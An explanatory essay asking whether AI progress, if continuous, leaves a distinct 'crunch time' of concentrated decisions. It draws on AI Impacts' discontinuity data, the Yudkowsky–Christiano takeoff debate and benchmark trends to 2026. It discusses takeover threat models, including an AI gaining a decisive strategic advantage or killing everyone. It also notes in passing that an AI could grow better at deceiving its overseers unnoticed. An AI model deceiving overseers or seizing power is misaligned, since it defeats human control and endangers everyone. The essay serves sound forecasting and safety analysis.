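# Is there a distinct "crunch time" for AI if progress is continuous?

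## What "crunch time" and "continuous progress" mean

In discussions of risks from advanced AI, "crunch time" is a period that contains an unusually large share of the important decisions about AI that people can still influence. People who use the phrase usually mean the time just before or during the arrival of very powerful AI, and some treat most of their earlier work as preparation for that period.

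Whether there will be a crunch time depends partly on how AI improves. If a single breakthrough took AI from modest to overwhelming ability within days, a handful of people would have to make most of the important decisions in very little time. Many researchers instead expect continuous progress, in which each advance is close to what people would have predicted from the earlier trend. In that case, it is much less obvious why any particular months or years should stand out.

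### The basic vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all the cognitive work that humans can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at practically all cognitive work. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence in almost the same words, and also tracks an earlier milestone, the "automated coder", at which AI has completely taken over programming. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so the term is defined by AI's effects instead of its abilities. AI could be transformative without being AGI if it did enough of the economically important work and stayed poor at the rest.

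Takeoff is the transition from AI with substantial effects on the world to AGI and then to superintelligence. Modellers choose different start and end points, so two estimates of its length may not cover the same period. Much of the worry about takeoff is that one actor (a company, a state, or perhaps an AI system) could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all others.

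One common convention times takeoff from AGI to superintelligence. In *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, a post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog, Baumann objects that AGI belongs near the end of the transition rather than at its start. He expects machines' strengths and weaknesses to remain very different from people's, as with programs that beat everyone at chess and Go but lack common sense. By the time such a system matches people at even its weakest task, it will already far surpass them at most others. He would rather time the transition by the share of the world economy that autonomous AI systems contribute, for example from 10% to 90%, and test for acceleration by checking whether the step from 50% to 90% takes less time than the step from 10% to 50%. This measure suits a gradual process because it doesn't require identifying when a machine became "human-level".

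Baumann also measures time by economic and political change. Economic time measures growth against a world economy that doubles roughly every 20 years, so one year of it is about 3.5% growth and 40 years is a quadrupling, however few calendar years that takes. Political time measures change in the relative power of individuals, institutions and values, so ten years of it contain ten times the change of an average year today. He finds it plausible that takeoff will be quite fast in calendar time but much slower in economic or political time. The right measure for crunch time probably depends on who has to act. Calendar time matters for a legislature that needs eighteen months to pass a law, because its procedures do not speed up when the economy does.

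### How large a jump is, and how fast a trend is

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, gives the usual definition of a jump. A discontinuity occurs when one advance pushes some metric of progress substantially above the level extrapolated from past progress. Its size is the number of years that the same improvement would have taken at the past rate.

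AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of jumps in the history of technology, measures discontinuities in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It adds the label "robust" when it judges that the new point clearly breaks with the past trend and is not just one plausible continuation of irregular data.

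Their running example from AI is computer chess, where the jump was small. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs in Elo points by playing them against one another over thousands of games. In their page on AGI, the researchers identified a discontinuity in these ratings in 2007, worth a bit over five years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, a fuller case study, puts the discontinuity in 2008 instead, and its size at four years. Even that probably overstates the improvement in software, because the association seems to have introduced faster computers at the same time as a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Progress was otherwise very regular, and no jump between 1984 and 2018 exceeded ten years. Progress was regular even around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and the press reported at length that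 machines had overtaken people at chess. A famous event can therefore mark a real change in who is stronger without a break in the underlying trend.

The measure depends on how one extends the old trend. AI Impacts calculated that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially, using the Royal Navy's ships of the line to represent all ships. On a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate itself keeps rising, the same ship was 11 or 13 years early. So two people can agree on every data point about AI and still disagree about whether progress was continuous, if one expected a constant growth rate and the other expected a rising one.

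AI Impacts doesn't count a metric's first rise from zero as a discontinuity. Otherwise, the first scooter of a new brand would represent infinitely many years of progress in scooters of that brand. The first AGI would therefore not count as a discontinuity merely because there had been none before. It would count if some broader metric that people already cared about, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, jumped at the same time.

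Nothing in the definition limits how fast the trend can be. Measured against a linear trend across all land speed records, AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress, yet the pace of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. For AI, the standard analogy comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, which discusses an economic model of takeoff by the researcher Tom Davidson. Mount Everest is continuous, in that any two points a millimetre apart are at nearly the same height, but it is still too steep to ski. Davidson forecasts a similarly steep but continuous rise, with about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

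A smooth trend may lead to large changes even without any acceleration from full automation of programming. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, describes a deliberately small model with 8 parameters that extends existing trends in computing power and the automation of research. Most of its simulations end with research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. This projection inherits any errors in those trends, but it illustrates that progress can be continuous without being slow.

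Continuous progress most resembles a discontinuity when AI improves AI. If each generation of systems helps build the next, each step may be only a little quicker than the one before. In that case, AI Impacts notes, the process is not strictly a discontinuity. It could still look much like one to the people living through it if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough.

### Decisions spread over time

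Crunch time is a claim about decisions, which capability curves do not by themselves describe. The clearest account is Rose Hadshar's Effective Altruism Forum post *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (rosehadshar, January 2023). She begins with all the decisions that affect how the arrival of transformative AI turns out. Some matter more because they change the outcome more. Some are also easier to influence. Nobody can influence a past decision, and some future ones may be just as impossible to influence. How much someone can do also depends on their position, such as how many steps separate them from the US president.

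People in this debate use "leverage" to mean how much a given effort changes the outcome. It is the importance of a decision multiplied by how far the decision can be influenced, so a trivial decision has very little leverage even if anybody can sway it, and a momentous one has none if nobody can affect it.

Hadshar gave no concrete examples, but a commenter, Lone Pine, supplied some under her post. They include releasing a particular model on a particular day, pursuing or dropping a line of research, publishing or withholding a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), passing a law, and planning what to do if an AI system behaves badly. A single engineer may make some of these decisions and a parliament others. Lone Pine also lists public tastes, which shape what companies build even though hardly anyone decides them.

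These decisions may come sooner or later, there may be many or few of them, and they may be clustered or spread out over time. Hadshar uses "crunch time" to mean a particularly dense cluster, and she stresses that there may not be one. If there is one, people can use the concept to decide when to stop improving their position and act directly, it conveys a lot of information about the world in two words, and it may help large numbers of people coordinate.

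Hadshar also describes other forms the timeline could take. Even a single bunch might last a day or five years, and might consist of one choice by one actor or many thousands of choices by many thousands of actors. She suspects that these cases differ so much that people would do better to think about them separately. In the most abrupt version, only one decision matters, or the timeline ends because a takeover has happened and nothing remains for anyone to decide.

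Other distributions have no crunch time ahead. The most important decisions may already have been made. Or people's choices may matter less and less as humanity gradually loses power, so that no date separates the time when choices mattered from the time when they didn't. Important decisions may also fall into many separate clusters with quieter stretches between them, in which case the singular "crunch time" is misleading.

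Different people may also have different timelines. Hadshar thinks these are unlikely to differ wildly between individuals, but she can imagine reasonably different ones for people in government and people in AI companies. The term might then need a qualifier, such as "crunch time for officials in Washington" or "crunch time for researchers on one particular approach to safety".

### Rival definitions

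Other writers define the period by events. In *Slowing AI*, a series of posts about delaying dangerous AI, Zach Stein-Perlman places crunch time "shortly before critical models are deployed". In a 2025 update of Davidson's model, crunch time runs from society's "wake-up", when AI can automate a small but significant portion of economic tasks, to the full automation of the economy. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in an interview recorded in October 2025 with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, focuses on a later period, between AI automating AI research and the arrival of uncontrollable superintelligence.

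| Usage | Beginning | End | What makes it crunch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | Where important, influenceable decisions start to bunch | Where the bunch ends | The concentration itself, which may never occur |
| Stein-Perlman, *Slowing AI* | Shortly before critical models are deployed | Deployment of those models | Closeness to a critical event |
| 2025 update of Davidson's model | AI can automate a small but significant share of economic tasks | Full automation of the economy | A range of automation |
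| Cotra, interviewed by Wiblin | AI automates AI research | Uncontrollably powerful superintelligence | The last chance to turn AI labour towards protection; perhaps a year or less |

The phrase "perhaps a year or less" in the last row is the programme's summary of Cotra's view. In the conversation, she was less specific, mentioning a window of 12 months, two years or six years.

These definitions do not cover the same months. If AI takes over AI research long before it takes over the rest of the economy, the period in the update of Davidson's model could be largely over when Cotra's begins. Otherwise, the two could mostly overlap. In an older and much broader usage, which goes back to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, humanity is already in crunch time, and some writers who follow it call the last few months or years "final crunch time".

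The more important difference is that three of the definitions in the table are based on events and only Hadshar's is based on leverage. If crunch time is whatever comes between automated AI research and superintelligence, it exists by definition as long as both events occur in that order, and only its length is left to discuss. That definition also leaves out leverage, which is why people care about crunch time. Stein-Perlman treats leverage as a separate question. He notes that people often assert that time is more valuable near the end, then looks for reasons. By then, more capable models could help with safety research, people would know better what the critical systems look like, and developers could put extra safety effort into the model that needs it. But he also expects a more crowded field and a world that may be changing very fast. He concludes that this time is roughly of higher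 leverage than the time before it, though the size of the difference is unclear even for particular goals. Hadshar's definition is therefore the one to use when asking whether crunch time exists, and the event-based periods are candidates for when it might occur.

### Three tests for a distinct period

A period could count as "crunch time" in a weak or a strong sense. It helps to ask separately whether leverage is concentrated in that period, whether the concentration has an identifiable start and end, and whether people living through it could recognise it.

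Concentration can be measured by the length of the shortest unbroken interval that contains half of all leverage in the span under study. A decision's leverage is its importance multiplied by its influenceability, both judged as they stand while the decision is still open. Each year's percentage share is the leverage that falls in that year divided by the total for the span. In symbols, if L(t) is the share of leverage per unit of time, the measure is the smallest value of b − a for which the area under L between a and b reaches one half.

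The following profiles cover ten years each. The numbers are invented and serve only as illustration.

| Profile | Share of leverage in years 1 to 10 (%) | Shortest interval holding half, in whole years |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5 |
| One peak | 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 30, 25, 8, 4, 3 | 2 |
| Two peaks | 5, 30, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 30, 5 | 5 |

If leverage is equal in all ten years, any five consecutive years contain half the total. In the profile with one peak, the shortest period containing half is two years, because years six and seven together contain 55% and no single year reaches half. Concentration is a matter of degree, and even in this highly concentrated profile, every year has some leverage and nearly a third of the total comes before the peak.

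The shortest unbroken interval that holds half the total is 5 years for both the even profile and the one with two peaks, even though two single years hold 60% of the total in the second. This measure therefore doesn't distinguish Hadshar's lumpy timeline from a flat one, so it helps to also count the fewest years, adjacent or not, that hold half. That count is 5 for the even profile and 2 for the one with two peaks.

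The result also depends on the span considered and on how time is measured. Leverage spread evenly over thirty years gives an interval of 15 years, while adding two decades of near-zero leverage to the profile with one peak would hardly change its two-year interval. If society changes ten times as fast as usual for two calendar years, those years count as twenty in Baumann's political time, so decisions that look crowded together on the calendar may be no denser than usual relative to everything else happening. Nobody can currently measure leverage to the nearest percent, or probably even to the nearest ten percent. The measure is useful mainly because it requires anyone making a claim about crunch time to state how much of the total leverage falls within how long a period.

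Leverage can be concentrated in a period that has no clear edges. Baumann's 10% and 90% of the economy, and the 20% at which Davidson starts timing, are points an analyst chose on a smooth curve, and 15% or 25% would have done as well. An edge in the stronger sense is a point where leverage rises or falls steeply relative to the length of the period. The profile with one peak has such edges, since the yearly share goes from 12% to 30% at the start and from 25% to 8% at the end. If the shares had instead risen and fallen by less than half a percentage point a year over three or four decades, half of the leverage might still lie in a minority of the years, but two careful observers could date the start of crunch time many years apart without either being wrong.

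Recognisability concerns what people know at the time. Hadshar contrasts a world in which the probability someone assigns to being in crunch time leaps from 5% to 65% with one in which it hovers at 48% indefinitely. Crunch time may be just as real in the second world, but people there can't use it to decide when to change what they are doing. Who knows also matters. She distinguishes a crunch time that only a single AI company is aware of from one that 5% of the educated public, or most of the world, has noticed. A period could therefore meet the criteria of concentration and edges and still be of little practical use as a signal.

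### The inference from continuity

People who doubt that there will be a crunch time often base their doubt on the claim that AI progress is continuous. The history of the idea of a decisive moment gives this argument some support. According to AI Impacts, a decisive strategic advantage for one party and a single deployment that matters more than all others both arguably require some large discontinuity. These are the two most familiar reasons for expecting a short decisive period, and neither seems to apply without a discontinuity.

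The inference from continuous progress to no crunch time goes from a premise about capability, that no single advance lies far above the earlier trend, to a conclusion about leverage, that no short interval holds an outsized share of it. The conclusion follows only if, when capability grows smoothly, the important decisions that people can influence are spread out in proportion to that growth, and over a period too long to call a crunch.

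## How a sudden jump in AI capability would create a short decisive window

The older case for a crunch time starts from a sudden jump in what AI can do. It has four steps:

1. Near AGI, a single advance takes AI far above the earlier trend.
2. The first project to make that advance gains a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody else has anything comparable.
3. That project's deployment of its system therefore settles the outcome for everyone.
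4. So most of the leverage lies in a few decisions that a few people make shortly before the deployment.

Suppose one company trained a system that could do in a week what the rest of the field does in ten years. The company's staff would have to decide whether to run the system, what to use it for, how far to trust their tests and whom to tell. What rivals, legislators or voters did afterwards would make little difference. Half of all the leverage over the outcome could then fall within a few weeks.

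AI Impacts says that steps 2 and 3 arguably require a large discontinuity, so the importance of planning for them depends on how likely such a discontinuity is. They may not strictly require one, since a fast enough smooth trend might also turn a small lead into a decisive one.

A jump also does not guarantee a decisive advantage. AI Impacts estimates that the first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. The United States was the only country that had them for four years, until the Soviet Union's first test in 1949, but it did not come to dominate every other state.

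AI might be different because software is easy to copy. Once a project had built one AGI, it could soon run a huge number of them. AI Impacts replies that all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to many machines, but on each one it replaces a slightly worse audio player. Copying can enlarge an existing jump, but it is hard to see how it could cause one. The argument therefore depends mainly on step 1.

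### Reasons to expect a jump near AGI

Much of the debate about step 1 took place in a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a jump, while Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks one is possible but less likely than not. Yudkowsky went through Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* passage by passage and returned most often to the example of the human brain.

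He and Nate Soares set out that example in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, but ours are three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, yet only humans have gone to the moon. The gap also opened quickly by evolutionary standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, estimates that it took about seven million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of AI's history since 1955 is about one year, though AI research need not follow the pace of evolution.

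Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, so a simple change to a chimpanzee might make it far better at both. AI developers want useful systems and will look for any easy change that makes them more useful. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. Hiring salespeople would greatly increase its sales, but few companies would go years without making such an obvious improvement.

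AI Impacts gives a similar reply and adds that humans may owe their success more to groups than to individual brains. Language lets people share innovations, so it is unclear how much, if at all, individual intelligence jumped. AI Impacts also doubts that the growth of the brain implies a sudden gain from more computing power. If extra hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would already be using a lot of it by the time they approached AGI.

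Yudkowsky thinks these replies miss what the example shows. He argues that evolution got from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans by changing relatively few genes, so a small change to a fairly capable mind can open up a very wide range of abilities at once. He also thinks Christiano has not shown that AI researchers will pass through years of half-general systems before they find such a change. A participant in an Alignment Forum discussion, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, argues that simple changes of this kind probably existed for our ancestors, and that the question is whether AI developers would fail to find theirs. Many well-funded companies are now searching, which makes a long-overlooked change less likely, but there could still be one that depends on an idea nobody has had.

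A related argument is that intelligence may be simple. If only one idea, or a handful, separates ordinary software from general intelligence, someone could find the last one abruptly. AI Impacts lists some reasons to suspect this. For example, evolution produced intelligence relatively quickly, and the mental moves needed for Go might, with a few additions, be enough for many other intellectual tasks. But people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused large jumps. Also, if deep learning, the method behind current AI, already is the simple idea, what remains would mostly be to add computing power, which one would ordinarily expect to bring continuous progress.

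Christiano also thought that AI applications had so far owed relatively little to key insights. Yudkowsky cited as counterexamples the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's systems for playing Go and predicting the shapes of proteins. These examples are weaker than they look because, as Yudkowsky and Soares concede, researchers can draw graphs on which the transformer was not that big an improvement over competing designs and Go programs had been getting better all along.

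Yudkowsky's other main analogy is nuclear fission. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that may split more atoms. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, the number of neutrons is multiplied by k to the power n over n generations. After 10,000 generations, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value if k is 0.999, but grows to about 22,000 times that value if k is 1.001. The underlying physics is the same in both cases, and k differs by only 0.2%.

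AI that improves AI could have a similar threshold. The process would die out if each improvement led to less than one further improvement, but above that threshold improvements would multiply. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that AI systems may lack some other component, such as good long-term memory, and that their capability will jump suddenly once developers supply it.

Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that the mediocre stage might last a month, or an hour. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a LessWrong post, argues that progress would probably be very fast if AI could match people at AI research, but that this does not establish whether progress would reach that speed gradually or suddenly. For a sudden jump, self-improvement would have to go abruptly from impossible to possible.

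Some evidence now suggests that AI-driven acceleration of AI research is starting gradually. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had about doubled. METR also warned that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. If the estimate is roughly right and AI systems are responsible for much of the speed-up, then AI research has reached an intermediate stage in which automation helps considerably but does not cause runaway progress. It is still unclear how long that stage will last.

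### What the two sides predicted in 2021

Christiano's main prediction was that world output would double over a complete four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before the first one-year period in which it doubled. It now doubles about every 25 years. The world would then be changing very visibly for years before the most powerful systems arrived.

In Yudkowsky's main scenario, the economy grows about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He thought that earlier systems would hardly affect economic statistics, because regulation and bureaucracy would hold them back. For instance, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little when design is not the main delay. He also did not expect a product with 95% of the right ideas to have close to 95% of the effect. He doubted that any company before Amazon had nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and became even a tenth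 as valuable.

World output has not yet doubled within a four-year or one-year period, so this test is still unresolved.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one forecast with a deadline on which they disagreed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their probabilities that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano's was below 8% and Yudkowsky's was above 16%. Systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and a commenter under the post reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

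If an event happens that one forecaster thought twice as likely as another did, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour the first by two to one. Christiano thought even that update might be too large, since neither forecaster had considered the question very carefully. He had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%, but had also warned that it would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate and investment in automated theorem proving had been low. The result is probably weaker evidence that capabilities will arrive in one jump than that they can surprise thoughtful people by arriving early.

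### How often technologies have jumped

The history of other technologies gives a rough idea of how common sudden jumps are. Researchers at AI Impacts drew likely cases from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each case, they collected historical data on one or more metrics and measured the size of any jump in years of progress at the earlier rate.

They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to book production. They counted 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 of at least a century, and traced them to 63 events. Only ten events caused a robust jump of at least a century, meaning one that clearly broke with the past trend. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) contained such a jump.

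That 32% is something like an upper bound, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. On average, they found about one large and robust jump per thousand years of a trend, which would give a trend about a 1% chance of one in any given decade.

*A prior for technological discontinuities*, another LessWrong post, tries to avoid this selection. It takes 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and, relying mostly on their Wikipedia entries, classifies 19 as having had a discontinuity, 13 as possibly having had one and 18 as probably not. Twelve of the discontinuities looked big. The post's guess is that about a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which leaves 8% of the technologies. For AI, it raises the estimate to something like 30%, based on forecasting experience and no formal method. A commenter adds that a jump in any strategically important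 ability might be enough, so the chance of a discontinuity in a single trend may understate the chance of one that matters.

AI Impacts' results also vary a great deal with the type of metric.

| Type of metric | Trends examined | Trends with a jump of 10 years or more | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as the size of the largest ships | 16 | 13 | 11 |
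| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Approximate performance of a product, such as cotton ginned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other types | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Jumps were common in single features and much rarer in metrics closer to what people were trying to achieve. This fits Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, since he expects smooth progress in whatever developers are optimising for. Six performance trends is a small sample, though, and some of the records cover much longer periods than others.

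Nuclear weapons partly followed the same pattern, because they were a huge jump in explosive power by weight but not clearly one in cost-effectiveness. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that explosives went from about half as effective as TNT to twice as effective over about a thousand years, and that the first nuclear weapons were then around 4,500 times as effective as TNT. She lists features that might explain this jump: a newly discovered source of energy, a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, late recognition that such weapons were possible, and a chain reaction that requires a critical mass.

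AI shares the heavy spending and perhaps the threshold. But people have discussed AGI for decades and investment has grown over many years, so nobody is likely to realize suddenly that it deserves a huge effort. This history also makes AI unlike early aviation. According to *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, the Wright brothers could leap ahead partly because so few people were working on the problem.

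### The measured record to late 2026

AI Impacts' survey contained little about AI. It covered chess ratings and image recognition error rates, neither of which jumped by ten years' worth of progress, though the researchers had only two earlier years of image recognition data for comparison. Much more data now exists.

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into a single number. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, a score of 125.8. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the OpenAI model of that name a score of 167. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. This acceleration roughly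 coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

The best score has risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, but the rise has been steady, without a jump. Epoch AI finds that the score has followed a straight line since then, gaining 14 points a year. A line with that slope starting at o1-mini, one of those first models, reaches about 164 by the time of GPT-6 Astra, so Astra's score came at most two or three months ahead of that trend.

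The best candidate for a jump is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-preview raised the top score from 130.0 to 135.9, about three months after the previous leader came out. Over the 1.27 years between GPT-4 and that previous leader, the top score had risen by 4.2 points, or 3.3 points a year. At that rate, a gain of 5.9 points would have taken about 1.8 years, so o1-preview was roughly a year and a half ahead of the trend. AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it is at least ten years ahead of the trend.

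Even an estimate of a year and a half may be too high. GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals when it came out, so a trend that starts with it looks unusually slow. At the 8 points a year that Epoch found for the longer period, o1-preview's step equals about nine months of progress. The measurement is also imprecise, since Epoch's 90% interval for o1-mini, which came out at the same time, runs from 133 to 138, nearly as wide as the step.

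But when progress is already fast, measuring a jump in years can understate its size. At 14 points a year, a two-year jump would add 28 points, about two-thirds of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. AI Impacts would not classify that as even a moderate discontinuity, but it could give one company a very large lead. Recent leads have been much smaller. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model stayed there for about seven weeks. At the current rate, seven weeks of progress is about two points, which is probably too small to be a decisive strategic advantage.

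METR measures something closer to practical work with its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every three and a half months, slightly slower than the 89-day doubling time METR had calculated for the period since 2024. Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. METR considers results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026), so if the next model were far above the trend, METR could not measure by how much.

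ARC-AGI-3 looks very different. It is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The revised version of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reports a best AI score of 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September, so almost the whole rise took less than six months. Such scores partly measure the harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The 62.7% score is the one comparable with the earlier results.

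A single benchmark can shoot up while a composite index rises steadily, because each benchmark registers progress only over a limited range of ability. Models far below that range score near zero however fast they improve, and models far above it score near 100%. A common way to describe this is the logistic curve:

share of tasks solved = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's ability, d is the difficulty of the tasks, and a is how sharply success depends on the difference between them. If a is 1, raising c from 5 below d to 5 above it increases the score from 0.7% to 99.3%. A composite index combines tests with many different values of d, so when models have nearly mastered one test, they are only starting to make progress on another.

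On this curve, a steady rise in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor each month. ARC-AGI-3 seems to fit. If its scores are treated as chances of success, the odds rose about 86-fold in the four months to late July and about fourfold in the next six weeks, which is roughly a tripling every month in both periods. Three data points can't establish a trend, but they show that a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is compatible with steady improvement in underlying ability. The benchmark also had no earlier trend for the rise to break, since its designers had looked for tasks that AI systems could not yet do.

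None of these series can settle whether a jump will occur near AGI. Epoch's index covers only tasks that people can put into a benchmark and score, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. An AI could become much better at running a company, or at deceiving its overseers, without a matching change in its score on the index.

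A point on the index also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of power in the world. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that METR's curve has been fairly smooth, but compare it to a multiplication factor that rises smoothly and is about to pass one. Both sides would therefore expect much the same graph before the threshold. People can also usually find some measure that looks smooth in hindsight. One commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* would rather ask whether the effects were sudden for the groups that had to respond to them.

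Each year without a jump is still evidence against the view that jumps in AI are common, and developers have now had several years of very heavy investment in which to find a simple missing idea. The lack of jumps so far is much weaker evidence against a jump that happens only once, at a level of ability no system has reached.

### A sharp window with little warning

A sudden jump would give crunch time a clear start and end, which continuous progress lacks, but people might not see it coming. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, most people would still expect transformative AI to be thirty years away when a sudden takeoff began. One actor would control the process. Safety researchers would need to have all their methods ready by then, without being able to test them on slightly weaker systems.

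Some jumps are predictable. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, cut the time needed to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that a missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Anyone who followed the steady improvement in rocket speeds could therefore have predicted a sharp drop in delivery times once rockets reached that speed. Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows where the thresholds are for AI. Crossing one might take only a model three or four times larger, or it might take an entirely different design and a decade of research.

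This uncertainty is a problem for step 4. In the last weeks before a jump, the project's decisions would be immensely important, but its staff might not know that and would have little time to change their methods or plans, so they would have less leverage. How well they decided would depend largely on what others had done years earlier, such as the safety techniques researchers had developed and the rules governments had imposed. Someone who expects a jump therefore has good reason to do most of their work long beforehand, which puts much of the leverage outside the short window.

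## How smooth progress could spread the important decisions over years

Many people who expect continuous progress doubt that any short period will decide the outcome. They expect people to use, test and regulate a long series of weaker systems before anyone builds AGI, and to make the important decisions along the way. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers will build weaker versions of AGI before they build AGI itself.
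2. Those weaker versions will have nearly as large an effect on the world.
3. Many actors will stay close to the frontier, so nobody will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Serious problems will first appear in small forms, and people will be able to correct them.

If all four are true, no single deployment settles the outcome. People make new decisions about laws, products and safety methods with each generation of systems, and they can correct mistakes they made with the previous one.

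### Weaker systems that already matter

Christiano's 2018 essay is the best-known argument for the first two premises. He calls the result a "slow takeoff", which is slightly confusing because he expects weaker AI to matter more than his opponents expect. He thinks weaker AI will have radically changed the world before AGI arrives, whereas people who expect a fast takeoff think the world will look much as it did in 2018 until one project is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

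He reasons that a worse version of something is easier to build, and that a worse AGI would have almost as big an impact. AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year should come before AI that could make it grow by 100%. He thinks the gap between the two is likely to be years, not months or decades. In his view, this pattern has a very good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

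He answers other arguments for a jump in the same way. For example, scaling up a trained model might bring a large gain, but someone would have scaled up a worse model first. He thinks an AI equivalent of a chimpanzee, optimised for usefulness, would almost certainly have given its owner a decisive strategic advantage in 2018, but would give no such advantage if rivals already had systems nearly as good.

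Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but denies that they must matter much. In the exchange *Yudkowsky and Christiano*, he points out that the first critical nuclear reactor had an almost critical predecessor an hour earlier, and that the Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed.

### The output test

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles in four years, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in one year. This test reflects his reading of economic history. His blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output took. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took 1,000 years, and the following ones took about 600, 200, 100 and 40. No doubling on the list was more than three times as fast as the one before it. The speed-up stopped after the doubling that ended in 1975, which took 15 years.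 Later doublings have taken 20 or more.

Old data can make such comparisons sensitive to the exact dates chosen. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, looked for historical cases that would fail a test of this form. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and had not doubled in the 1,200 years just before that. But it had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended a century earlier, in 1200, so he did not count the case.

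AI could also improve steadily and still fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest. If the AI-driven part starts tiny and grows much faster, it barely affects the total until it is about to overtake the rest.

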